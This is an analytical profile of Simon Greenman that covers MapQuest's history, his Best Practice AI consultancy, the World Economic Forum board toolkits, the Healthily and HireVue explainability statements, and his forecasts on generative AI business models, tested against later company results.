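# Simon Greenman on responsible AI in companies and on AI policy in the UK and EU

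## Simon Greenman's career and the Best Practice AI consultancy

Simon Greenman is a British technology executive and consultant who advises company boards on artificial intelligence (AI), drawing more on experience than on research. He co-founded MapQuest, the first mapping website to reach a mass audience, and has run the online side of print directory publishers as their trade moved to the web. In 2018 he and Tim Gordon, a former chief executive of the Liberal Democrats, set up Best Practice AI, a London consultancy. From 2019 Greenman spent four years on the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council, an advisory body on AI governance, and he contributed to the Forum's guidance on AI for company directors.

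Greenman works on responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it is fair, safe and explainable, and so that named people are responsible for it. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that an organisation or state uses to control how AI is built and used. AI adoption means organisations putting AI to regular use. Greenman urges companies to take all three seriously, and his firm sells them help with this.

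### From Sussex to MapQuest

Greenman earned a BA in Computing and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Sussex. He recalled in the Brunswick Review's *A Road Map for AI* that students of that generation expected machines that would know everything, and that the field disappointed them many times before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The interviewer, a director of Brunswick Group, the advisory firm that publishes the Review, asked open questions and did little to challenge his answers. In 1990 Greenman joined Andersen Consulting, now Accenture, and then moved to a small mapping company in Lancaster, Pennsylvania.

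That company was GeoSystems Global Corporation. James Killick, an early employee, tells its history on the blog Map Happenings (2024). The printing company R.R. Donnelley had run a map-making division since 1967. In the early 1990s it bought into a software start-up led by Barry Glick, a spatial data specialist. In 1994 Donnelley spun the two off together as GeoSystems, with Glick as chief executive. The new company made electronic yellow pages, street atlases on CD-ROM and direction-finding kiosks for car rental firms.

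Greenman says he came back from an internet conference in New York in 1995 insisting that the company try putting its maps online. The team switched the site on at seven in the morning on 5 February 1996, without advertising, and within days traffic overwhelmed it. Killick gives the same date and also remembers a scramble, with folding tables and stacked servers filling one of the larger rooms in the office. The first version only drew a static map for an address in the United States, and directions came later. By the autumn of 1998 the site had 4.5 million visitors a month, according to Smith's independent history of the service, *Wrong Merger, Wrong Direction* (2025).

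Greenman has a fair claim to have co-founded the MapQuest website, but the histories cited here give him no part in founding GeoSystems, the company behind it. Killick lists him among twelve people who were key to the site's development, launch and early success. Tech Launch Arizona (2019), the University of Arizona's commercialisation office, credits Glick with leading GeoSystems and taking the idea to the internet. TechSpot's account of the company's origin names Glick, Chris Heivly and Perry Evans, but not Greenman. The difference between founding the website and founding the company probably also explains why the speaker agency page Champions Speakers' *Simon Greenman* has him co-founding MapQuest in 1994, the year of the GeoSystems spin-off, when the service dates from 1996.

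### How MapQuest lost its lead

Greenman left MapQuest in 1998. The company floated on the stock market in May 1999, and that December the internet provider AOL agreed to buy it for shares then worth about $1.1 billion. Greenman later told the Brunswick Review that MapQuest was "out-innovated, out-distributed very quickly" and became a relic within half a generation. He added that he was not there at the time, so his account is well informed but not first-hand.

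The evidence supports both parts of the verdict. On innovation, Map Happenings reports that MapQuest licensed about 98% of its map data from other companies, so any rival could license the same data and build a better product. Killick failed to persuade AOL's managers to protect the product against competitors. Google Maps launched on 8 February 2005 with maps that users could drag with the mouse, which MapQuest's static pages did not allow.

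Owning the search engine gave Google an advantage in distribution. According to Search Engine Land's *ComScore To Report Google Maps Now Number 1*, Google removed links to competing map sites from its search results in January 2007 and sent more and more of its users to its own maps. At the time, people were still searching for "mapquest" nearly ten times as often as "google maps". The article also credits Google's years of heavy spending on features and its decision to let other websites embed its maps, while MapQuest relied on its brand and loyal users.

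The phrase "very quickly" is harder to defend. Google Maps first drew more visitors than MapQuest in January 2009, by 42.2 million to 41.5 million, according to comScore figures reported in Kee's *Google, AOL's MapQuest In A Tight Race For Traffic, Ad Dollars*. MapQuest had launched thirteen years earlier and Google Maps almost four, and few internet products of the 1990s kept their lead for so long.

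Greenman's short version also leaves out AOL, MapQuest's owner. Smith blames AOL's merger with Time Warner, announced three weeks after the MapQuest deal, for draining the business of money and purpose. Killick describes a hiring freeze, the closure of the Lancaster office and seven managers in his first year under AOL, which wanted MapQuest mainly as a place to put advertisements. Killick had reason to resent this, but in 2009 Search Engine Land, which had no such stake, also described a long period of near complacency at AOL and MapQuest.

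As a general rule, Greenman says in the interview, good technology does not necessarily make a good business, and a technology succeeds when it is valuable, usable and feasible at the same time. MapQuest illustrates this well, but it is harder to reconcile with his closing advice that companies must get ahead of AI or be left behind, because MapQuest was nine years ahead and still lost. The cases differ, since MapQuest sold a technology and most of Greenman's clients only want to use one, but MapQuest's history supports continued investment more than it supports moving early.

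### In what sense MapQuest was an AI product

Best Practice AI describes MapQuest on its website as one of the first consumer internet brands to use AI at scale. This is the firm's own publicity, and the description has changed over the years. A conference biography from Greenman's time at HomeAdvisor, on BIA's *Speakers* page, mentions MapQuest but not AI. In October 2018, O'Reilly's *Simon Greenman*, a speaker page for an AI conference, called MapQuest "one of the first internet brands". The firm's May 2019 press release called it an "early AI-enabled internet brand", and a later biography, KDnuggets' *Simon Greenman*, calls it one of the first "internet and AI brands".

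The claim holds in one sense. To give directions, a computer treats the roads as a network of junctions and links, assigns a distance or time to each link, and searches for the route with the lowest total. Such search is a classic topic in AI textbooks, and A*, a standard method, came out of robotics research at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1960s. But the site that went live in February 1996 did not plan routes, and neither Killick nor Smith calls the service AI in their long, admiring histories. The service also doesn't fit the account of AI that Best Practice AI gives to directors. The slides for the firm's *Boardroom AI Briefing* (2021) explained machine learning as finding patterns in large datasets to make predictions, and Greenman's own biography slide accurately described MapQuest as simply an "early internet brand".

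### Directories, home services and start-ups

After MapQuest, Greenman earned an MBA at Harvard Business School and held several short posts, including an interim strategy and product role at AOL in 2003. He then spent most of a decade in the directories business. According to Champions Speakers, he joined Dex Media, a US publisher of phone directories, as head of internet in 2004 and moved to European Directories as managing director of its online business in 2007. According to BIA, his job at both was to help turn a print directory business into a seller of digital marketing. He was chief executive of HomeAdvisor Europe, which matches householders with plumbers, roofers and other tradespeople, for three years from 2013. In 2016 he became chief digital officer at the loudspeaker maker Bowers & Wilkins.

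Alongside these jobs, Greenman has been a venture partner and adviser at DN Capital, co-chair of the Harvard Business School Alumni Angels of London, and AI expert in residence at the venture fund Seedcamp. He invests his own money in start-ups and has been a non-executive director of Checkit since 2021.

Greenman has a solid record in digital transformation. It is arguably more useful to a board than a research career would be, because he has worked inside established companies whose products were going out of date. It is weaker support for the firm's claim that its founders have "operated AI systems at scale", because none of the published biographies mentions an AI system that he ran at the directory companies or at HomeAdvisor.

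Greenman gained his seat on the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council through the consultancy. In a press release of 8 May 2019, Best Practice AI (2019) announced that he had accepted an invitation to join, following the firm's contribution to the Forum's AI toolkit for boards. The firm itself joined the AI programme of the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, though its website now says that "we" joined the Council. The Brunswick Review describes Greenman as a former member who served four years, so his term would have ended in about 2023. The Forum's author page, *Simon Greenman*, still lists him as a current member and is evidently out of date.

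### What Best Practice AI sells

The Companies House register entry, *BEST PRACTICE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE LIMITED*, gives an incorporation date of 17 April 2018 and classes the business as management consultancy. The firm's home page also gives 2018, so the 2017 date given by Champions Speakers can at most refer to preparatory work. Greenman and Gordon have always been the only directors. The company is tiny, with two employees, total assets of about £88,000 and liabilities of about £104,000 at the end of April 2024, according to Endole's *Best Practice Artificial Intelligence Limited*, a digest of the company's filings. The accounts do not disclose turnover, so they reveal little about how much work the partners do, but they give context for the firm's website, which advertises four proprietary frameworks and more than 40 client organisations.

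In 2019 the firm offered consulting, research and due diligence to start-ups, large companies, investors and public bodies. Its current offer, set out in Best Practice AI's *How We Work*, follows a sequence:

- A two-week readiness assessment looks at the client's data, talent, governance, culture and technology.
- The library of use cases then suggests 15 to 30 possible applications of AI.
- A scoring matrix with 47 criteria ranks those ideas by value, feasibility, risk and strategic fit.
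- During the building work the client adopts a governance playbook of 14 controls, which the firm has matched to the EU AI Act and to emerging UK standards.
- Training for executives and sets of ready-made prompts for staff complete the package.

The library is the firm's best-known product. The World Economic Forum's listing, *BestPractice.AI*, describes the whole firm as an open library of AI use cases, case studies and best practices. Each entry names a business purpose and links to companies that have tried it. For example, *Enhance product and service offering* links to a Virginia brewery that used machine learning to design an India pale ale and to the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker, which used design software to shorten product development. In June 2021 the firm counted over 700 use cases and 1,200 case studies. In 2026 it advertises 600 and 1,100, despite the boom in AI. The firm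 does not explain the drop, but it may have removed old entries.

Best Practice AI states three principles: clarity over hype, responsibility over speed, and leadership over automation. The last means teaching clients to make their own decisions about AI rather than depend on advisers indefinitely. The firm emphasizes speed more on its sales pages than in its principles. It promises to replace months of internal debate with a two-day exercise, and it says users of the governance playbook get faster regulatory sign-off, without giving data or naming a client.

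Greenman publicly tells directors that they need AI governance, training and outside scrutiny, and his firm sells all three. The firm reports that its readiness assessments most often find clients underestimating their governance gaps, which is also the finding most likely to help it sell the playbook. He also gives paid talks, and his advertised topics include the ethics and regulation of AI. One of the two endorsements on the Champions Speakers page comes from "Tim, Partner, Best Practice AI". This commercial interest is normal for a consultant and does not make his advice wrong, but claims about what governance achieves need support from someone who is not selling it.

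Some of the other names on the website are also weak evidence of client work. The home page lists the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit and the business network YPO among those who trust the firm, and Best Practice AI's *Education & Enablement* lists both as places where its partners have spoken. *Clients & Partners* calls the UK government a "strategic partner" on the basis of a case study on a government website. The firm best documents its paid work for HireVue, which makes recruitment software, and Healthily, a health app. It helped both write public statements explaining their AI.

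### Greenman's work and Gordon's

Greenman brought a technology career to the firm and has at various times used the titles head of AI, chief technology officer and managing partner. His partner, Gordon, worked at the Financial Times and Boston Consulting Group, ran the Liberal Democrats from 2012 to 2017, and is a trustee of the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The firm often writes as "we", so readers can easily credit one partner with the other's work.

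The publication list in Best Practice AI's *Thought Leadership* makes it fairly easy to separate Gordon's work from Greenman's. Gordon wrote the letters to the Financial Times in 2021 and 2025 and the 2024 Prospect article on AI and elections. He also wrote the 2022 essay on why companies need explainability statements, a subject on which Greenman also advises. In 2022, Gordon gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. The firm's website calls that group Parliament's "AI scrutiny committee", but all-party groups are informal and lack the powers of a select committee.

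Greenman has a smaller body of work under his own name. He wrote one article for the Forum, *Governments must build trust in AI to fight COVID-19* (2020), a 2023 essay on British AI policy, and posts about the Forum's meetings in Dalian and Davos. Most of the rest consists of conference talks and panels, a 2025 interview with CIO.com, and guest appearances on programmes such as Resiliency The Podcast. The website also advertises opinion pieces in the Washington Post, but the firm's publication list contains none by either partner.

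## How Greenman says companies should govern AI

In a 2025 interview with the Brunswick Review, Greenman advised companies to make their AI trustworthy, and to see this as a way to get ahead as well as to avoid trouble. His firm, Best Practice AI, has helped to produce two kinds of document that put such advice into practice: World Economic Forum toolkits, which help directors and executives question AI projects, and explainability statements, in which organisations publicly set out where they use AI, how it reaches its results and who is responsible for it.

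### Trust as an "offensive move"

Greenman told the Brunswick Review that AI can be biased against social groups, give false answers and put people out of work, and that these risks have made it a political subject. He therefore tells clients that customers, consumers, regulators and society must all be able to trust their AI. His unstated premise is that trustworthy AI does less harm. He concludes that companies should see work on trustworthy AI as "an offensive move", because it makes them more trustworthy for the long term.

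Regulators and directors have noticed the risks. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has examined companies that provide AI recruitment tools. At least one provider claimed only that its tool was "at least better than random", according to *AI in recruitment*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, a January 2026 guide from an American non-profit, reports a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in the United States. In it, 62% of directors said they now set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, up from 28% in 2023. These figures do not show that ordinary customers pay attention. Greenman says awareness varies, with banks and healthcare companies used to regulation and some other industries "almost blind" to the risks.

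Whether "trustworthy AI" lowers the risks depends on what a company does to justify the term. Testing a system and fixing its faults should reduce harm, but policies and committees help only if they lead to that work. Even bias checks can be unreliable. The ICO found that providers of recruitment tools commonly guessed people's gender and ethnicity from other data, then used the guesses to look for discrimination. It judged the guesses too inaccurate for this purpose and the practice contrary to data protection law. Many boards could not tell whether their governance works. EqualAI reports that 36% have adopted a formal framework for AI, but only 6% have set measures for management to report against.

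The claim that trust gives companies a competitive advantage has the weakest support. In the interview, Greenman gives no example of a company that won customers this way. HireVue (2024) says the company benefited from publishing its explainability statement, but HireVue sells the product that the statement describes. EqualAI also promises boards a "competitive advantage" without giving evidence, and it runs a certification programme for executives. Greenman has a similar commercial interest.

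Trust gives a company the advantage Greenman suggests only if buyers care about it, buyers can tell a trustworthy product from a well-advertised one, and rivals are slower to earn it. Recruitment software is a harder case, because the employer chooses the product and the applicant suffers if it is unfair. An employer may well pay more for a tool that reduces its legal risk, but that is a defensive reason to buy. The defensive case for trustworthy AI is therefore stronger than the offensive one Greenman prefers, at least on the evidence he and others in the field offer.

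### The Forum's toolkit for boards

The World Economic Forum launched its board toolkit in Davos in January 2020, after a year of work with more than 100 companies and technology experts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020). The toolkit follows a conventional division of labour in which executives choose and carry out an AI strategy, while directors provide board oversight by questioning the executives' decisions on behalf of shareholders and others whom the company affects.

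The introductory guide, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, divides the subject into modules that boards can share out among their committees and working groups:

- The strategy modules are brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development.
- The control modules are audit, ethics, governance and risk.
- A module on directors' general responsibilities and a glossary support the rest.

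An audit committee would start with the audit module and a risk committee with the risk module. The strategy modules are harder to assign, since few boards have a committee for brand or customers. The Forum strongly recommends that every director read the ethics module.

The modules generally contain a description of the topic, a list of the board's duties, tools for oversight, suggested agendas and further reading. The World Economic Forum's *Operations Strategy* is typical of the strategy modules and has three tools. Directors first assess whether they know enough to judge management independently. They then ask management a list of questions and use an "if, then" table to choose their next step. For example, if a board thinks management has neglected the risks, it might ask for regular reports or set up an ethics board.

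The World Economic Forum's *Governance* module helps a board to decide who does what, in four steps:

1. The board lists the AI activities that need governance, from checking data to lobbying on legislation.
2. It checks whether anyone already oversees each activity, and whether they have the knowledge and independence to do it.
3. It decides whether the company needs an ethics board for AI and which board committee should take responsibility for the subject.
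4. It assigns each activity to the ethics board, a board committee or named executives, and specifies the kind of duty.

The seven kinds of duty are to oversee, approve, decide, recommend, counsel, execute or be informed. Distinguishing between them can expose confusion before it does damage. For instance, two groups may both believe that they only advise on a system, in which case nobody has the power to stop it. The Forum does not prescribe the answers, but it tells boards to ask whether an ethics board can make decisions free of commercial interests.

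In the acknowledgements, the Forum says it created the toolkit with fellows from Accenture, BBVA, IBM, Saudi Aramco and Suntory, and with four partner organisations, including Best Practice AI. Ana Rollán of the bank BBVA led the project. Greenman's name does not appear in the acknowledgements. On the *Insights* page of its website, Best Practice AI says it "co-authored" five major Forum toolkits. That is close to the Forum's own wording for the board toolkit, but it does not show that Greenman wrote any particular module. The toolkit is better evidence of the approach his firm supports than of his own ideas.

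### How a board might question a recruitment tool

Suppose the head of human resources asks a board to approve software that scores recorded job interviews. Before deciding, the board could use the governance worksheet to settle who is responsible for what. The activities below come from the Forum's list, and the duties show one reasonable way to assign them.

| Activity | Ethics board | Board of directors | Executives |
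|---|---|---|---|
| Policy against unfairly limiting people's opportunities to work | Recommend | Approve | Execute |
| Choice of a major vendor | Counsel | Approve | Recommend |
| Degree of human control over the system's decisions | Counsel | Oversee | Decide |
| Plan for when the system fails | Be informed | Oversee | Execute |

The directors then turn to the questions in the strategy modules, such as how the company will avoid bias and how it will judge success. Management might reply that the vendor has tested the tool and that it is more objective than human interviewers. The Forum offers a seven-part test for such answers, which it calls SCEPTIC:

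- **Specificity:** Which groups of applicants did the vendor compare, and for which jobs?
- **Candour:** What went wrong in the tests, or with earlier customers?
- **Evidence:** What were the pass rates for each group?
- **Planning:** Did the answer come from the company's own review process or from a sales presentation?
- **Thoroughness:** Has anyone other than the vendor examined the tool?
- **Involvement:** Has the company tried it on real applications?
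- **Consistency:** If the tool learned from the ratings of human interviewers, why would it be more objective than they are?

A well-known yardstick for pass rates is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, described in HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men pass the interview and 38 of 100 women do, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, which is below 80% and may count as evidence of discrimination. A board told only that the tool "passed its bias tests" would not know this. It could reasonably refuse approval until it sees the numbers, or allow a small trial in which recruiters also score every interview.

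The worksheet has an important gap in this case because it lists policies for recourse, such as ways to have an AI decision reviewed, only under customers and employees. Job applicants are neither, so a board that worked down the list could approve the tool without giving applicants any way to challenge a rejection.

### Whether the guidance is too general

A Forbes contributor who reviewed the toolkit shortly after its launch called it "high level" but did not think this a fault, because directors have broad and shallow oversight and do not need the details. The reviewer complained more about accuracy, having looked only at the overview and the ethics module. The Forum credited AI's recent progress to a practical way of building systems that learn, but the reviewer credited cloud computing, which made it possible to run methods already known in the 1980s. The reviewer's point about history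 is fair, but it makes little difference to a board's work.

The recruitment example suggests a more serious form of the criticism, which is that the toolkit gives directors good questions but few standards for judging the answers. Its value therefore depends on how much they already know. This is a limitation because 66% of respondents to a 2025 Deloitte survey, which EqualAI also cites, said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. The World Economic Forum later addressed recruitment more closely in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence for Human Resources* (2021), which has a checklist for assessing an individual tool and chapters on bias, privacy and transparency. A board would do well to have its human resources managers complete that checklist before the meeting.

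The World Economic Forum also wrote a companion guide for executives, which it announced in *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022). It covers business strategy, organisational change, implementation, risk and ethics. In the announcement, Greenman said his firm contributed practical experience of digital strategy and transformation, and warned that AI "feels optional until it's too late". The guide's advice is more cautious. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *AI*, a summary from the business school that provided supporting research, executives should tie each project to a business goal, start with simple models that people can explain, and avoid complex ones that add only a little accuracy. They should also ask who would be responsible if a rejected applicant sued over an unfair algorithm.

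EqualAI's 2026 guide shows how this kind of advice has developed. It begins with an inventory of all the AI in the company, including tools that staff use without permission. This is a sensible first step, since only 23% of boards in the directors' survey had audited where their companies use AI. The guide then asks boards to sort the uses by risk and suggests that employment decisions may belong in the high-risk group. It refers boards to two standards, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the international standard ISO 42001. It also explains directors' legal exposure under American law, where ignoring clear warnings can support a claim against them.

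These additions make EqualAI's guide easier to act on, but it too is mostly checklists and has no equivalent of the SCEPTIC test. The Forum's toolkit remains the better guide to questioning a manager. It has dated more in the topics it covers. For example, PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) has a chapter on managing a workforce of people and AI agents, which hardly any board had to consider in 2020.

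### Explainability statements

Toolkits help a company question its own use of AI, and an explainability statement lets outsiders question it too. The first statement that the ICO reviewed came in 2021 from Healthily, whose app asks users about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and next steps. It was written as questions and answers in non-technical language. Best Practice AI's *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* lists the statement's topics: why the company uses AI, how the system works, what data went into it, how the company tests and updates it, and how it deals with bias and oversight.

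According to The Global Legal Post's *Simmons & Simmons and Fountain Court advise on 'world first' AI explainability*, Best Practice AI supported the team of experts who worked on the statement, including the lawyer Minesh Tanna of Simmons & Simmons and the barrister Jacob Turner. Best Practice AI says that outside advisers on such projects also flag gaps in a client's procedures. It acknowledges that a statement can propose improvements but "cannot make them happen".

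The ICO's part was modest. Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world's first AI Explainability Statement* quotes the ICO as saying that it gave Healthily feedback and that the published text "reflects that input". The ICO welcomed the statement as an example of how organisations can apply its guidance on explaining AI decisions. In these remarks, it did not certify that the symptom checker gives accurate or safe advice, or that Healthily complies with the law. The guidance, of which the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2023) is a later copy, is not a statutory code. Best Practice AI therefore goes too far when it lists "demonstrates compliance with relevant regulation" among the benefits of a statement. A clear statement can help a company meet its duty to tell people how it uses their data, but it cannot prove that the system treats them fairly.

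HireVue followed in March 2022 with what it called the first explainability statement in the human resources industry (HireVue, 2022). It said that the ICO had reviewed the text and that Best Practice AI, Simmons & Simmons and Turner had supported the work. In the announcement, Greenman called explainability statements "a vital means to build trust among the public". According to *AI in recruitment*, a review from CREST, a British centre for security research, HireVue had by then withdrawn the facial analysis in its software, so the statement did not cause that change.

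The 2025 edition, which credits the same four parties, explains how HireVue scores interviews. Software from another company, Rev.ai, first transcribes the applicant's speech. A language model then converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Finally, a statistical model turns those numbers into a score for one of 19 qualities, such as adaptability or communication. HireVue trained the system on the judgements of about 60 human raters, with two or three scoring each answer. It says the system ignores faces, body language and tone of voice.

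HireVue also publishes some of its test results. The system's scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with those of trained human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is fairly strong, but it doesn't measure how well people later do the job. HireVue reports that Rev.ai transcribes 7% to 10% of words incorrectly for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for the other services it tested. These are the company's own figures, but employers can still use them to ask much better questions, such as what the error rate is for applicants with a speech impairment.

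The ICO's review is also out of date. In March 2022 HireVue (2022) said it had built its language models on public ones from Google, but the 2025 edition describes a system based on RoBERTa, a later model from Facebook. HireVue updates its models about once a year, so feedback on the wording of a 2022 document doesn't show how well the 2025 system works.

For applicants, the most valuable protection in the 2025 edition is the right to refuse AI scoring. If they refuse, recruiters rate the interview themselves on the same scale, and HireVue says that refusing does not exclude anyone from the process. Other protections depend on the employer. HireVue says that applicants receive a feedback report, but it also lists the report as a setting that employers can switch off, while recommending that they leave it on. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision must go to the employer, because HireVue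 says it only supplies a tool and does not make recruitment decisions. HireVue may well be right about the law, but this leaves employers to answer complaints about scores that HireVue is better able to explain.

A 2025 dispute shows how little a statement can do once someone believes a system has treated them unfairly. That March, the American Civil Liberties Union filed charges against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of an Intuit employee, who said that an automated video interview had unfairly blocked her promotion because of biases related to her disability and race. Amrop's *I Am Not a Robot* reports that both companies denied the accusation and that HireVue denied Intuit had used AI in this case. The charges do not prove that HireVue's scoring discriminates, and if HireVue is right, they do not concern its scoring. But the two sides disagreed about whether AI was involved,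 and a general account of how the product works cannot settle that, so an applicant needs a record of what the employer used in her own interview.

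## What Greenman expects generative AI to do for business, and the risks

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Greenman has written about it much as an investor would, dividing the industry into layers and asking which companies hold the strongest position in each. He first applied this method to AI in general in a 2018 slide deck, *Who's Going to Make Money in AI?* He counted seven layers, from chips up to nations, and called the technology giants the "picks and shovels" of a new gold rush. Merchants who sold tools to prospectors made money whether or not anyone found gold, and he expected sellers of chips and cloud computing to do the same.

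His 2023 follow-up, KDnuggets' *Who Will Make Money from the Generative AI Gold Rush?*, reduces the seven layers to five:

- **Infrastructure:** the chips and cloud services that run the models.
- **Foundation models:** the large, general models on which other companies build.
- **Applications:** the products that people use for particular tasks.
- **User organisations:** the businesses and public bodies that put those products to work.
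- **Countries:** the states that create, export and use the technology.

The essay covers the first three in detail and leaves the other two to later posts. It also departs from his advice in 2018, when he told companies to choose narrow, repetitive tasks and gave general chatbots as an example of a problem that was too open. By 2023 he expected a "copilot", an assistant that drafts work for a person to correct, for "every imaginable use case". He argued that people would adopt the tools very quickly because a flawed first draft of a marketing pitch is easy to edit. That is true of marketing copy, but less so of a legal brief, where finding the mistake takes expertise and can take as long as writing the document.

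### Why large technology companies should win the lower layers

Greenman bases his case for the infrastructure layer on cost. He repeats a rumour that OpenAI spent $12 million on energy alone to train its GPT-3 text model, and notes that Microsoft put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in early 2023, much of it as credits for Microsoft's own cloud. Only very large companies, or companies with a very large backer, can afford this.

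He expects the same companies to lead in foundation models because they have the data and the computing power. They also have cloud businesses to protect, so they can afford to give the models away and charge for the computing. He also thinks they may be the only ones able to deal with false, biased or abusive output, since they have the capital, the engineers and feedback from billions of users. His own examples weaken this last reason. Wrong answers from Google's Bard chatbot wiped about $100 billion off the value of its parent company, and users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give racist replies. Large companies had a motive to fix such failures, but the essay does not show that they were better at it than a small laboratory.

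Greenman made an exception for a few "extremely well-funded startups", which could serve business customers the giants did not suit. Those customers might find the giants' models poor at specialist tasks, unsafe for confidential data, weak in languages other than English or too expensive, and might not want to depend on a giant at all. The first startup he named was Anthropic, which had then raised over $1 billion.

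Company results from autumn 2026 allow a check on both layers. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, published its figures in November. Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from its share prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | NVIDIA, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Anthropic, quarter to 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17 billion |
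| Growth on the previous quarter | 20% | 47% |
| Operating result | $77.5 billion profit | $567 million loss |

Greenman was right about chips. NVIDIA's operating profit for one quarter was more than four times Anthropic's entire revenue. The forecast was not especially bold, since his 2018 slides already noted that NVIDIA's share price had risen 1,500% in three years. Capital explains only part of NVIDIA's success. According to Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025), NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and its CUDA programming software works only with its own chips. Developers who have built on CUDA cannot easily change supplier. The essay recommends this kind of lock-in to start-ups but does not mention it when discussing chips.

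His forecast for foundation models was less accurate. The leading models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is the kind of technology giant he had in mind. The essay cites OpenAI's models as proof of the giants' strength, presumably because Microsoft backed the company, but OpenAI was also a start-up. Anthropic has grown far beyond a niche alternative. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

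The best models have not become free either. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Greenman's point about who gets paid is better supported, because even a very successful model maker passes much of its income to its computing and infrastructure suppliers. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and it has committed about $895 billion in future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

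### What a start-up needs to survive

Greenman thought the application layer was "much more of a level playing field", but still expected most start-ups there to fail. The survivors would need to:

- give customers a clear return, and prove it quickly;
- adapt a foundation model with specialised or confidential data;
- build the product so deeply into customers' work that removing it is difficult;
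- collect users' corrections and train the model on them;
- turn those improvements into more use, and therefore more corrections, which he calls a flywheel;
- raise and spend money fast, because much of the valuable technology belongs to the model maker and profit margins are thin.

His 2018 list for start-ups put more weight on unique data and scarce AI talent. The change makes sense, because a company that rents a foundation model needs fewer researchers. But renting also makes it easier for competitors to enter the market, and only some of the 2023 conditions keep them out. Any rival can rent the same model and promise the same return, but a product that holds years of a customer's documents and corrections is harder to copy.

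The essay's main example is AutogenAI, a British company whose software helps businesses write bids for contracts. Greenman thought it was well placed to lead its category. AutogenAI had trained OpenAI's model further on winning and losing bids, company websites, marketing copy and annual reports. Its software let staff check the source of each statement, and customers had begun to use it to search their own companies' knowledge. Some of their payments presumably went to OpenAI, and from there to Microsoft's cloud business and the chip makers.

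Investors agreed with Greenman. In December 2023 AutogenAI raised $39.5 million, bringing its total funding to $65.3 million, according to VentureBeat's *Automated proposal writing startup AutogenAI raises $39.5M from Salesforce Ventures and others*. The company then spent quickly, as he said it must. Endole's *Autogenai Ltd*, which draws on the UK accounts, shows that staff rose from 36 to 87 during 2024 while cash fell by a third to £29.3 million. Net assets fell by £16.6 million, which points to a substantial loss. The accounts do not give turnover, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to profit. It has survived and claims more than 300 enterprise customers, but it has not visibly become a big financial success.

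AutogenAI also has plenty of competition. In July 2026, *Manchester AI start-up tackling a ‘fundamental flaw’ in tender bidding* (Hesno, 2026) reported an $800,000 investment in BidScript, a new British rival. An Indian rival, Zelmier, serves 144 businesses and has no outside investors, according to *How Indian AI Startup Zelmier Is Cutting Government Tender Preparation Time* (Kanchwala, 2026). If a self-funded company can enter the market, large fundraising protects AutogenAI less than Greenman assumed. General assistants may be a greater threat. EconoTimes' *Intentful founder cuts proposal preparation to hours using AI* relays an OpenAI customer story in which the head of a small marketing company used an assistant to prepare a client proposal in hours instead of days. The story is OpenAI's own publicity about one customer, but it shows a model maker competing with the applications built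 on its models.

### Whether the customers gain

Suppliers' revenue shows how much user organisations spend on AI, but is weak evidence of how much they gain from it. AutogenAI's own figures vary too widely to show what its clients gain. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that clients' win rates had risen by 30%. AutogenAI's *The Complete Proposal Solution* puts the average increase at 22%, while the company's home page advertises a 241% increase in "success rates". For a company that used to win one bid in five, a 22% increase would mean winning about 24% of its bids, and a 241% increase would mean winning 68%. The home page also includes praise from Salesforce without mentioning that Salesforce's venture arm is an investor.

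Even an accurate figure for early customers would not predict what happens when everyone has the tool. If five companies bid for a contract and all five write better bids, one still wins and four still lose. They may save on writing costs, unless each bids more often, which would also give the buyer more documents to read. Greenman's test of a strong return for the customer does not capture this because it measures the return to one customer at a time. Much of the lasting gain may go to the public bodies that buy the services, if better bids help them choose better suppliers.

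AutogenAI also illustrates Greenman's forecast that the United States would dominate because of its larger investments and uniform market. Two American investors led the company's main funding round, and G2's *AutogenAI Reviews* lists its headquarters as New York, although its registered office remains in London. Greenman treats national dominance as a business outcome, but Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford sees a problem of fairness. In the Environmental Change Institute's *AI wealth should contribute environmental and development goals argues ECI researcher*, he warns that a few companies and countries will take most of the gains unless governments intervene.

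The essay lists the health app Healthily among notable chatbot start-ups without disclosing that Greenman's consultancy had worked on Healthily's explainability statement. This omission makes the essay less useful as investment advice.

### Cheaper expertise and the people who supply it

By 2025 Greenman was talking more about workers. He told the Brunswick Review that generative AI "reduces the cost of expertise", especially in white-collar jobs. The best-known supporting evidence is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained most and the most skilled agents gained little, largely because the assistant had learned from the skilled agents' conversations.

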